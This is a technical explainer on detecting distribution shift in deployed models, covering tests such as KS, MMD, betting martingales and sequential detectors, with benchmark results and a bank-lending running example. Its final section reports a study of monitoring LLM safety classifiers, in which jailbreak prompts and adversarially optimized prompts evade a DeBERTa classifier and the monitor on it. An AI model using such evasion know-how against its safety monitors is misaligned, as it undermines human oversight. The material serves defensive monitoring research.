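Black-box shift detection (BBSD) uses the bank's default model to compress the features. Under label shift, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the distribution of outcomes does, provided the model's confusion matrix is invertible. The proof by Lipton and colleagues also requires that every outcome that occurs now occurred in the reference period. The model doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated.

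Suppose the model flags 70% of future defaulters and 20% of repayers. If the default rate rises from 5% to 10%, the share of flagged applicants rises from 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 22.5% to 25%. The bank can also run the calculation backwards and estimate the new default rate before any loan has failed:

default rate = (flagged share − 0.2)/(0.7 − 0.2) = (0.25 − 0.2)/0.5 = 10%.

A better model helps because it makes the denominator larger. With 800 applications, chance typically moves the flagged share by 1.5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.5 gives an error of about three points in the default rate. If the model flagged 25% of defaulters and 20% of repayers, the matrix would still be invertible, but the error would be about 30 points. Even with the better model, a test at the 5% level on the flagged share would detect the doubled default rate in only about 38% of weeks.

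The bank can check the confusion matrix on old loans with known outcomes, but without new labels it can't be sure that a shift is a label shift. If the flagged share rises to 25% because an advertising campaign has attracted younger applicants, the formula still gives a default rate of 10%, whatever the true rate is.

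## Which shifts do the tests detect in images and in production tables?

The proof behind black-box shift detection covers only label shift. Researchers test how well this method and the others detect other shifts by introducing a known shift into real data and counting how often each test detects it.

### The *Failing Loudly* benchmark

For *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues used two standard image collections with ten classes each. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, each stored as 3,072 numbers. The reference sample consisted of held-out images. The current sample consisted of 10 to 10,000 test images with one of ten shifts:

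- small, medium or large random noise in the pixels
- small, medium or large rotations, translations and zooms
- adversarial changes, which are slight pixel changes calculated to mislead a classifier
- the removal of some or all images of one class
- medium rotations, translations and zooms together with the removal of a class
- the same medium changes in a sample that contains only one class

Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, except class removal, where the percentages refer to images in the removed class. Each shift's detection rate comes from 30 comparisons (three percentages, two collections and five random splits), so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

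Rabanser and colleagues ran the tests on raw pixels and on several compressed versions of the images. They tested the values in each version either separately, using KS with a Bonferroni correction, or together, using MMD. They used at most 1,000 images for MMD because it takes a lot of computation. The table shows the average detection rate over all ten shifts.

| What the test compares | KS, 1,000 images | KS, 10,000 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
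|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 54% | 72% | 55% |
| 32 principal components | 54% | 63% | 55% |
| 32 random projections | 55% | 68% | 54% |
| Codes from an untrained autoencoder | 56% | 77% | 61% |
| Codes from a trained autoencoder | 55% | 69% | 59% |
| A classifier's class probabilities | 70% | 79% | 50% |

KS on the classifier's outputs did best, but this doesn't make KS a better test than MMD in general. The two tied on raw pixels, and MMD did worse on the classifier's outputs than on any other input.

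One likely reason is that a confident classifier gives most classes a probability close to zero. If noise raises many of these probabilities from 0.0001 to 0.001, their order changes, and the KS test detects this because it depends only on order. The distances between the outputs hardly change, so MMD barely changes either. Running MMD on the logarithms of the probabilities would test this explanation.

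The probabilities also contain more information than the predicted classes. A chi-square test on the predicted classes alone detected 46% of the shifts with 1,000 images. A classifier trained to tell the two samples apart detected 51% with 1,000 images but only 21% with 100, when it had very little training data.

### Small shifts and removed classes

With 1,000 images, the KS test on the classifier's outputs detected 96% of large shifts, 66% of medium ones and 40% of small ones. It detected the weakest noise, which had a standard deviation of 1 on pixel values from 0 to 255, in 10% of comparisons at both 1,000 and 10,000 images. More images can't help much if the noise hardly changes the classifier's outputs.

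Removed classes were also hard to detect, with a detection rate of 40% at 1,000 images, but more data did help here. The KS formula explains the pattern well. Removing a whole class, a tenth of the images, changes the distribution of that class's predicted probability by a D of about 0.10. Removing half the class gives about 0.05, and removing a tenth of it gives 0.01. With ten outputs and 10,000 reference images, the corrected thresholds are as follows:

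| Current images | Threshold for D | Removals above the threshold | Expected detection rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.079 | whole class | 33% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.057 | whole class | 33% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | whole class, half the class | 67% | 70% |

The 40% average therefore combines very different results. With 1,000 images, a monitor will usually detect that a class has vanished but will usually miss the loss of half the class's images.

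The tests also detected an unintended shift between MNIST's official training and test images. It is most visible in the digit 6, which leans slightly further to the right in the training images. A KS test on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

### The 2026 reproduction

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this benchmark, running KS and MMD on raw or randomly projected pixels. Its detection rates differed from the original ones by three to five percentage points on average. The largest unexplained gap was for KS on random projections at 1,000 images, where the detection rate was about 14 points lower than in the original.

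The tests were not repeated on a classifier's outputs, an omission that matters most for adversarial changes. At 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, KS detected 0% of these shifts and MMD detected 7%, or one comparison in 15. In the original benchmark, KS on the classifier's outputs detected 83% across both collections. The two results are compatible because an adversarial change is designed to alter the classifier's output while moving each pixel only slightly, so the pixels' distributions stay almost the same.

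MMD detected removed classes more often than KS on pixels. At 1,000 images, it detected 60% of the removals on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, while neither KS variant exceeded 27% on MNIST or 13% on CIFAR-10. Removing a tenth of the images can't move any single pixel's CDF by more than 0.10, and the Bonferroni correction for hundreds or thousands of pixels raises the KS threshold to about 0.08, whereas MMD can add up small changes in many pixels.

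KS, however, detected noise with fewer images than MMD. When noise affected every image, the median p-value of KS on raw pixels fell below 5% with 50 images, whereas MMD needed 1,000. Noise changes the marginal distribution of every pixel, including the many MNIST pixels near the border that are otherwise always black.

Mixed shifts were the easiest to detect. When the images changed and a class shrank at the same time, all three tests detected 100% of the shifts on MNIST and about 60% on CIFAR-10.

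### Concept shift with the label in the data

Pullu and colleagues also tested 20 artificial data streams in which P(Y|X) changes but P(X) doesn't. The streams belong to five families, each with its own labeling rule. The tests compared the first half of each stream with the second half.

| Family | MMD, sliced Wasserstein and projected KS | KS on each column, including the label | PSI, JSD and other tests on single columns |
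|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SINE | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| STAGGER | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MIXED | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random Tree | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The data these joint tests compared included the label column, so the result does not show that they can detect concept shift without labels. Suppose half of the bank's borrowers default in each period, low earners in the first and high earners in the second. The distributions of income and default stay the same, but the relationship between them reverses. A joint test on both columns detects this change, as it detects a reversed correlation between age and income. However, the bank could run the test only a year later, when it knew who had defaulted.

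Pullu and colleagues state that the tested data includes the label, and they suggest adding a model's predictions when no outcomes are available. Predictions can help detect other shifts, but they can't replace the label for detecting a pure concept shift, which changes neither the inputs nor the predictions.

Even with the label included, the table doesn't show how much of the tests' success comes from detecting changes in the relation between X and Y. KS on separate columns can't detect such changes, so its success on SEA and STAGGER probably means that the share of each class changed too. On Random Tree, the stream generator rescaled the label column at each change, so even tests on single columns could detect the shift. Pullu and colleagues note that separating these effects would require testing the inputs alone, the label alone and the two together.

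The perfect score of the sliced Wasserstein distance is weak evidence that it detects shift well, because it was obtained with a fixed cut-off of 0.05. In the image experiments, that cut-off raised alarms in 50% to 100% of the comparisons that had no shift.

### A retail table with 137.5 million rows

Pullu and colleagues then examined a table that feeds Trendyol's live recommendations. Each row describes a collection of products. Of the table's 158 numeric columns, 148 contained only zeros. The other ten were three identifiers, the size of the collection and six measures of how well the collection matched the content it started from.

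The table has no outcome column, so the experiment uses an invented label. Before the shift, a row's label is 1 if its image similarity is above zero, which is true of 22% of rows. After the shift, some labels depend on text similarity instead, which is above zero in 45% of rows. The inputs stay the same, and the tests compare all ten columns plus the label.

They divided the table into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million rows and introduced the shift 60% of the way through. It arrived suddenly, built up along one of two curves, or switched on and off. In a fully shifted bucket, about 26% of the labels change in the strong scenarios and 1.4% in the weak ones. The results table shows averages over the four patterns.

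| Test | Strong shift, shifted buckets | Strong shift, unshifted buckets | Weak shift, shifted buckets | Weak shift, unshifted buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with random features | 80.4% | 3.2% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 82.7% | 10.2% | 13.7% | 9.7% |
| KS on each column | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MMD with random Fourier features detected 95% of shifted buckets when the shift was sudden and 71% when it built up slowly. The rate is lower for slow shifts because the count of shifted buckets includes those where the shift had barely begun. The test took a median of 2.7 seconds per bucket, which is fast enough for tables of this size.

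However, the strong shift is easy to detect. In a fully shifted bucket, the share of positive labels rises from 22% to 32%, so counting positive labels would reveal it without a joint test.

The weak shift moves that share by only 0.6 points. A fully shifted bucket has 18 times as many changed labels in the strong scenarios as in the weak ones. MMD² scales with the square of that number, so the weak shift produces only 1/324 of the MMD². It would reach the threshold of 0.003 only if the strong shift produced an MMD² of almost 1.

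The data may still have been enough to detect the change. In a random sample of 100,000 reference rows, the label's share would typically vary by about 0.13 points by chance, so comparing the shares directly could have detected a change of 0.6 points. Pullu and colleagues sensibly describe the failure in the weak scenarios as a limit of this set-up rather than a fundamental one. They tested no shifts between the two strengths, so the strength at which detection begins is unknown.

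### Why KS raised an alarm everywhere

KS failed because of the identifier columns. One has about 5.9 million distinct values and another has 183,000. Their distributions differed between the reference rows and every bucket, with a D of about 0.20. The test used the largest D in any column, and the label's D was only about 0.06, so the identifiers hid the real shift.

With 10,000 reference rows, 20,000 current rows and 11 columns, the corrected threshold is about 0.021. The label's D is well above that, so KS had enough power to detect the strong shift, and an analyst who checked each column would have seen it.

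The bank would have the same problem if it monitored application numbers. New applications always have higher numbers than old ones, so D would be 1 every week. The obvious remedy is to remove such columns from the monitor. At Trendyol, the sampling may also have contributed, since the test used the first rows of the reference table and of each bucket instead of random rows. Pullu and colleagues didn't test the two causes separately.

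The sampling may also explain why exact MMD raised false alarms in 98.4% of unshifted buckets. Pullu and colleagues suspect the cause was a bandwidth that varied from bucket to bucket, but a poor bandwidth normally leads to missed shifts rather than false alarms.

A simpler explanation is that the reference rows differed from every bucket, and the permutation test detected that difference. For the version with random features, Pullu and colleagues instead set the threshold from the 29 buckets before the shift, so it already allowed for a constant difference between the reference and the buckets. The experiment is therefore better evidence for calibrating the null than for choosing MMD over KS.

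### The spike at position 25

In all eight scenarios, MMD jumped to about 20 times its usual pre-shift average at position 25, before the shift began. The rows there do differ from the reference, with collections 19% larger on average and similarity scores 11% to 13% lower. The neighbouring buckets differ from the reference by less than 2%.

The cause is unknown. The paper's main text cites daily traffic patterns, but the algorithm in its appendix orders the rows by a hash of their identifier, which is unrelated to time. Another appendix suggests a batch of collections loaded together or a product category that happened to fall into this bucket.

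The spike in this one bucket caused the only false alarm that MMD with random features raised in each scenario, so the 3.2% false positive rate is one event counted repeatedly. The spike also determined the threshold, which is close to the highest of the 29 pre-shift values. Judging by the published mean and spread, the other 28 values averaged about 0.00006, a fiftieth of the threshold. Without the spike, the threshold could have been much lower and the test more sensitive.

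Pullu and colleagues acknowledge that the spike largely determines the threshold and that the false positive rate comes partly from the data used to set the threshold. They ran each scenario only once, on a single company's table. Even for the sudden strong shift, the 95% interval for the detection rate is wide, from 77% to 99%.

Batching, like random features, can make joint tests fast enough for large tables. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, by researchers at American Express, splits the training, reference and current samples into small batches. It measures the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a current batch, then uses a paired t-test to check whether the two sets of distances differ. In simulations, this method had more power than tests on the full samples with the same computing time.

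### Medical images

Experiments on medical images show more clearly when it is better to test a model's outputs and when to test the images themselves. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared KS on a classifier's outputs with MMD on image features, using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They repeated each comparison 200 times.

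When the prevalence of a disease changed, tests on the outputs did clearly better than MMD on features, which detected fewer than half of the shifts on average. When the share of women among chest X-ray patients changed, KS on the outputs detected under 5% of the shifts, while MMD on features detected all of them at 1,000 images if the features came from a network trained without labels. Features from networks trained to classify images worked less well, probably because those networks discard details that don't help with their task.

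A change of mammography scanner gave a similar result. With 250 examinations, KS on the outputs detected 25% of the shifts, and MMD detected at least 80% with every feature extractor except an untrained one.

These findings qualify the conclusion of *Failing Loudly* that a classifier's outputs are the best choice overall. Many of the shifts in that paper, such as heavy noise and rotation, make digits and objects harder to recognize, so they change the outputs. A patient's sex has little to do with whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, so a shift in the mix of sexes changes the outputs little. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore combine the two tests with a Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time.

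False positive rates stayed near 5% except for KS on the mammograms, where they were somewhat higher. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to the uneven class sizes, but a valid test should allow for those. A more likely cause is that each examination contributes four images of the same patient. Their MMD test shuffles whole examinations, while the standard KS p-value is calculated as if the four images were independent.

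*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) found less difference between outputs and features. In MMD tests on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as outputs and autoencoder features together. This may be because the classifier predicts 14 conditions instead of one, so its outputs carry more information about the patients.

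The combined test also detected the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020, though with a delay. In simulated shifts with 4,000 images per sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65. Kore and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. The test was better at detecting an increase in inpatients, the largest group, than in outpatients, which counted against their first guess that growth in a rare group is easier to notice. The test never detected a change in patients' sex with 500 images, and with 4,000 images the share of men had to rise by 40%.

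### Is a trained classifier better than MMD?

Training a classifier to tell the two samples apart gave mediocre results in *Failing Loudly*. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used 130,486 retinal images in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* and found that the classifier did better than both MMD with a learned kernel and KS on a diagnostic model's outputs.

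When the current sample contained only images of the lowest acceptable quality, the classifier detected the shift in 98% to 100% of tests with 500 images, depending on the image resolution. MMD detected it in 42%. The classifier was trained on a further 1,000 images from each period, more than in most of the *Failing Loudly* comparisons.

This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose learned kernels beat classifiers. Koch and colleagues suggest that researchers know more about training classifiers than kernels. Network size also seems to matter in their results. Their classifier had 50 layers, while their kernel used a much smaller network. When they gave the classifier a similarly small network, its detection rate fell from 100% to 18%, below MMD's 42%.

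A change in patients' sex was again the hardest shift to detect. The current sample contained only women, compared with about 60% in the reference sample, and human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal image. The classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect this shift in 79% of tests, and the other two methods failed to detect it.

Other shifts are so large that even poor tests detect them. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) compared tissue images from three hospitals with images from two others that used different scanners. In batches of 5,000 images, the MMD and the Wasserstein distance between the two groups were both about 25 times as large as between batches from the first three hospitals.

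### Hospital records

Hospital records are closer to the bank's data than images are. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Their model uses 91 features, such as laboratory results, to predict whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. After trying several combinations on artificial shifts, they chose MMD on the model's outputs. That pairing did worst among the MMD variants in *Failing Loudly*, so a ranking from images may not hold for tables.

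The test detected younger patient groups, admissions from nursing homes and changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It didn't detect a change in patients' sex or an upgrade of the troponin blood test, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. Because the test compared only outputs, its failure to detect a shift doesn't show that the records stayed the same.

The length of the comparison period also affected detection. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they treated the COVID-19 period as a single sample, but with a 14-day moving window they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. Combining several months had diluted a change that was clear for a few weeks.

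### Shift type against test

The table lists the main detection rates. The image results are for 1,000 images unless the row gives another number, and a dash means that the study reported no comparable figure. The studies used different data, so the rates are comparable only within a row. PSI and JSD appear only in the concept-shift row because no other experiment reported results for them.

| Shift | KS on inputs | KS on model outputs | MMD on inputs or features | Other tests | Study |
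|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pixel noise | – | 10% | 7% | – | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Strong pixel noise | – | 87% | 100% | – | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Medium rotation, translation and zoom | – | 90% | 70% | – | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Adversarial changes, both collections | – | 83% | 40% | – | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Adversarial changes, CIFAR-10 only | 0% | – | 7% | – | Pullu and colleagues |
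| Class partly or wholly removed | – | 40% | 30% | – | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Disease prevalence | – | better than MMD | under 50% | – | Roschewitz and colleagues |
| Patients' sex, chest X-rays | – | under 5% | up to 100% | – | Roschewitz and colleagues |
| Mammography scanner, 250 examinations | – | 25% | at least 80% | – | Roschewitz and colleagues |
| Retinal image quality, 500 images | – | – | 42% | trained classifier: 98–100% | Koch and colleagues |
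| Concept shift, label column included | 3 of 5 families | – | 5 of 5 families | PSI and JSD: 1 of 5 families | Pullu and colleagues |
| Retail table, strong shift, label column included | alarms everywhere | – | 80.4% | sliced Wasserstein: 82.7% | Pullu and colleagues |
| Retail table, weak shift, label column included | alarms everywhere | – | 0% | sliced Wasserstein: 13.7% | Pullu and colleagues |

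## How can the checks be repeated every day without constant false alarms?

A bank that tests one feature every day at the 5% level will get false alarms even if its applicants never change. The chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and the bank can expect about 18 over a year.

Dividing the 5% by 30, just as the Bonferroni correction divides it by the number of features, would keep the chance of a false alarm in any one month at or below 5%. But for a daily batch of 114 applications, it would raise the threshold for D from 0.128 to 0.177. The correction also requires a fixed number of days, which a monitor that runs indefinitely doesn't have. For teams with many monitors, Dolin and colleagues suggest procedures such as SAFFRON, which limit the false discovery rate over an open-ended series of tests.

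### A simulated month

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated daily monitoring using about 30,000 US census records with 14 features each. On each of 30 days, five detectors compared a fixed reference sample with a batch of 50 to 500 records. The batches were random draws from the same data, so every alarm was false. In a second experiment, Singh gradually raised the ages in the batches by a total of 5 to 20 years over ten days. Singh ran each experiment with five random seeds.

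PSI used a cut-off of 0.2, and KS, MMD and LSDD used the 5% significance level. LSDD, the least-squares density difference, measures the squared gap between two densities. The fifth detector was a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart. The detection columns show the share of the ten days on which an alarm was raised.

| Detector | False alarm days, batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 500 | Detection, 5-year rise | Detection, 20-year rise |
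|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 1.6 | 0 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Trained classifier | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 46% |

KS detected large shifts best. Its 90% detection rate means it missed only about one day, when the rise had barely begun. PSI detected the smallest shift more often than KS did, but raised eight times as many false alarms.

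The false alarm counts for KS, LSDD and MMD are too low for a 5% level. Testing fourteen independent features at 5% should raise a false alarm on 51% of days, or about 15 days in 30, and a single test a day should raise 1.5 in 30 days. Across all batch sizes and seeds, KS raised 11 alarms in 1,500 simulated days, compared with about 75 expected from one test a day.

Singh's published tables show identical false alarm counts with and without a Bonferroni correction, for all three tests and all ten batch sizes, so they don't support Singh's conclusion that the correction greatly reduced false alarms. The reported corrected significance level of 0.007 is also wrong. It would be right for seven features, but for 14 the level should be 0.05/14, or 0.0036. The observed false alarm rates are between 0.6% and 1.1% a day, so the uncorrected runs may also have used the stricter level by mistake, instead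 of 0.05.

MMD may have failed because the columns weren't scaled. One of the 14 features is a census weight that runs into the hundreds of thousands, and Singh's list of preprocessing steps doesn't include scaling. Without scaling, that column would have hidden any change in age, as incomes would in the bank's data.

The result for PSI is more credible, because with a batch of 50, chance alone should push at least one of 14 ten-bin PSIs above 0.2 almost every day. With a batch of 100, Singh found 29 days with false alarms, compared with about seven expected from the chi-square formula, probably because rare values left some bins empty. The study is therefore good evidence against using a fixed PSI cut-off for small daily batches. It doesn't show how often a KS monitor at the 5% level raises false alarms, or how much a correction helps.

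### Fixed, moving and overlapping windows

Singh's batches all came from one unchanging population, but a real population changes all the time.

Suppose the average age of the bank's applicants rises by 0.2 years every week. If the bank compares each week with the fixed reference sample of 20,000, the true D passes the weekly threshold of 0.049 in the seventh week. If it compares each week with the one before, the true D is always 0.008 and the threshold is 0.068, so the monitor will rarely detect the trend.

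After a sudden, permanent change, a fixed reference causes alarms every week until someone replaces it. With a moving reference, the alarm lasts a week, and then the new applicants count as normal. The bank can get the benefits of both by keeping a fixed reference and replacing it only after investigating and accepting a change.

Some monitors run a test after every observation, on a sliding window of the latest W observations. Consecutive windows share all but one of their observations, so their results are nearly the same and false alarms come in clusters. In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2023) point out that a threshold designed for a single test gives an unknown false alarm rate here, often far below the intended one. The monitor therefore misses shifts that it could have detected at the intended false alarm rate.

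Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, set the thresholds by simulation:

1. Split the reference data at random into a large reference sample and a short artificial stream, and repeat this many times.
2. Compute the statistic for the first window of every stream, and set the first threshold so that a share α of the streams exceed it.
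3. Discard those streams, move the window forward by one observation, and set the next threshold so that a share α of the remaining streams exceed it.
4. Continue for W tests, then keep the last threshold.

With α = 0.001, a false alarm comes after 1,000 tests on average and is equally likely at every test. The method works with any statistic, including MMD.

### Seasons and days of the week

Suppose the bank's weekend applicants are on average six years younger than its weekday applicants. Compared with the full reference sample, a Saturday batch has a true D of 0.168, which is above the daily threshold of 0.128, so the bank would get an alarm on most Saturdays. A weekday batch has a true D of 0.067 and usually passes.

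Raising the threshold would stop these alarms but would also hide real shifts of the same size. A better solution is to compare Saturdays with Saturdays, or to use weekly batches, which always contain the same mix of days. For yearly patterns, the reference sample can come from the same month of the previous year, if the bank has enough history.

Matching becomes harder when several conditions vary at once. In *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) give the example of a food delivery service whose orders depend on the weather. Their version of MMD compares reference and current data under the same conditions, which they call the context, and ignores differences that a change in context can explain.

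An ordinary permutation test doesn't work for this version. If most of the current sample comes from rainy days, shuffling breaks the link between rain and the current period, so the real data look unusual even if nothing else has changed. Cobb and Van Looveren instead estimate the probability that each observation belongs to the current sample given its context, and use those probabilities to reassign the observations. An order from a rainy day then usually stays in the current sample.

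The user has to choose the context carefully. If the bank allows the share of weekend applicants to vary, the test will not flag a doubling of that share, even if the model is much less accurate for weekend applicants.

### Correlated observations

Applicants on the same day may resemble one another because they saw the same advertisement or read the same news. Suppose the mean age varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one year, on top of sampling noise. With 114 applicants a day, a 5% test of the mean age that ignores this variation raises a false alarm on 18% of days. With 10,000, it does so on 85% of days, because the larger batch reduces the sampling noise but not the daily variation.

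A permutation test has the same problem, because random shuffling doesn't preserve dependence over time, as *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) notes. *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency* (2019) proposes shuffling whole blocks of neighbouring observations instead.

Shuffling in blocks reduces the number of possible arrangements. If the bank has 25 reference weeks and one current week and shuffles whole weeks, there are only 26 arrangements, one for each week that could be labeled current. The smallest possible p-value is 1/26, or 3.8%, so the bank would need a longer history to use a stricter significance level.

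### Betting against the null hypothesis

An ordinary test is valid for a sample size the analyst chooses in advance. If the bank checks after every batch and stops at the first p-value below 5%, the test no longer guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5%. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) gives the stricter condition for a sequential test, which is that the probability of ever raising an alarm must be at most α if nothing has changed.

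*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021) describes one way to meet this condition. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each observation, chooses a bet that would be fair if nothing had changed, so that the capital would on average stay the same. The alarm goes off when the capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the average capital never exceeds 1, because the bets are fair and the capital can't become negative. If the probability of reaching 20 were above 5%, those cases alone would bring the average above 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the probability is at most 5%. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, holds for any number of checks.

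To compare two samples, the gambler takes one reference value x and one current value y in each round. The capital is then multiplied by

1 + λ·(g(x) − g(y)),

where g is a function with values between −½ and ½, and λ is the share of the capital at stake. If x and y come from the same distribution, g(x) − g(y) is zero on average, which makes the bet fair. The gambler can learn a good g from earlier rounds. Shekhar and Ramdas estimate the function that MMD uses to separate the samples, and their test needs no permutations. They also mention a sequential version of the KS test, which works only for a single variable.

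In the running example, a gambler who knew both distributions could increase the capital by about 2% per applicant and would reach 20 after about 150 applicants. A real gambler must first learn how the ages have changed, so reaching 20 takes longer.

### Conformal martingales

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, such as a gambler's capital in a fair game. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use conformal test martingales, which track the capital of a gambler betting on p-values. Each new observation gets a score, and its p-value is roughly the score's rank among all scores so far, divided by the number of scores. If the order of the observations doesn't matter, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the bank ranks its applicants from oldest to youngest and new applicants become older, too many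 of the p-values will be small.

The betting method, called the Simple Jumper, divides the capital into three equal parts. The first part bets on small p-values and changes by a factor of 1.5 − p, while the second bets on large ones and changes by a factor of 0.5 + p. The third part doesn't bet. Here is a run with five invented p-values:

| p-value | Bet on small values | Bet on large values | No bet | Total capital |
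|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.467 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.560 | 0.160 | 0.333 | 1.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.812 | 0.088 | 0.333 | 1.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.731 | 0.097 | 0.333 | 1.16 |
| 0.20 | 0.950 | 0.068 | 0.333 | 1.35 |

If every later p-value were 0.20, the capital would pass 20 after 12 more applicants. The table doesn't show that the method redistributes 1% of the capital equally among the three parts at every step, which lets it recover if the p-values change direction.

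Real shifts are usually less obvious. In the running example, the p-values would average 0.44 instead of 0.5. A gambler who bet everything on small values would need about 220 applicants, or two days of applications, to reach 20.

The gambler must bet on the p-values without seeing the data behind them. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that under exchangeability, any martingale that uses the full data is constant, so it can never accumulate evidence.

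Vovk and colleagues tried their method on a stream that switched from white wines to red ones. Their threshold of 100 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. With the best score that used labels, the median delay was 55 wines. With a label-free score, the distance to the nearest wine in the training data, the median delay was 29. This was an easy test because red and white wines differ considerably.

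Some real shifts don't need an alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital whose patients become somewhat younger, although the model's training data already included many young patients. An ordinary conformal martingale on the patients' ages would raise an alarm. WATCH uses such a martingale only to detect the change, then reweights its older data to match the new patients. A second martingale raises the alarm if reweighting can't account for the data that follow. But the second martingale needs outcomes, which the bank doesn't have for a year.

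### False alarms and detection delay

A betting test detects a shift more slowly the longer it has run without one. Without a shift, fair bets break even on average, but only because of a few large wins. The part of the capital bet on small p-values typically shrinks by 4.4% per observation, leaving about 1% of its starting value after 100 observations. If a shift occurs then, the bets first have to recover that loss.

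A monitor can avoid this by having a new gambler start betting at every observation. The CUSUM procedure tracks the capital of the most successful gambler, while Shiryaev-Roberts tracks the total capital of all of them. *E-detectors* (2022) generalizes this idea so that it doesn't require known distributions.

With so many gamblers, one will eventually win enough by chance to trigger a false alarm. The guarantee is therefore that the average time to a false alarm is at least A observations if the alarm threshold is A. Saha and Ramdas (2026) also show in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/A.

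For a change in the mean of a normal variable, the delay is approximately

ln(A)/I, where I = (change in mean)²/(2 × variance).

This holds for large A and a shift that comes late enough for the detector to have learned what is normal. In the running example, I is 0.2²/2 = 0.02. With 114 applications a day, the bank gets the following trade-off:

| Threshold A | Average time to a false alarm, at least | Approximate delay |
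|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 88 days | 4 days |
| 100,000 | 2.4 years | 5 days |
| 1,000,000 | 24 years | 6 days |

If the bank makes false alarms ten times rarer, it detects the shift only one day later. Smaller shifts take much longer to detect, because I depends on the square of the shift. If average age rises by one year instead of two, all the delays are four times as long.

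Saha and Ramdas also consider detectors that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. These give later gamblers ever smaller stakes, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift. Their detectors also have no separate reference sample, so they may never raise an alarm if a shift comes early, because the stream may look as if it had always been that way. For a monitor that will run for years, a limit on how often false alarms occur is usually more practical.

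### Monitoring safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested repeated checks on four classifiers that score prompts to a language model for harmfulness. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). After every prompt, a KS monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample of the first 100 or 200.

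To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest D in each and took the 97th percentile of these 50 values. The threshold therefore accounts for all the overlapping checks in a stream of that length.

All 800 shifted streams eventually raised an alarm. In 68 of them the alarm came before the shift, and in another 38 a paired stream without a shift also raised one. Leong counts the other 694, or 86.8%, as valid detections. Their average delay was 40 prompts with a window of 100 and 46 with a window of 200. The delay also depended on the classifier. Paraphrased requests took 28 prompts to detect with a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa and 70 with Meta's Llama Guard.

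Between 2.0% and 9.5% of the unshifted streams raised a false alarm, depending on the classifier, although the threshold was meant to allow about 3%. The thresholds are imprecise because each was set at the 97th percentile of 50 values, which depends mainly on the two largest. The unshifted test streams also reused prompts from the calibration, so these rates are not an independent check.

The shifts were abrupt and mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, and a working safety classifier should score the two very differently. The monitor did much worse with 22 prompts that an attack had optimized to fool the DeBERTa classifier. The classifier scored most of them near zero, like harmless prompts, and the monitor on that classifier missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs.

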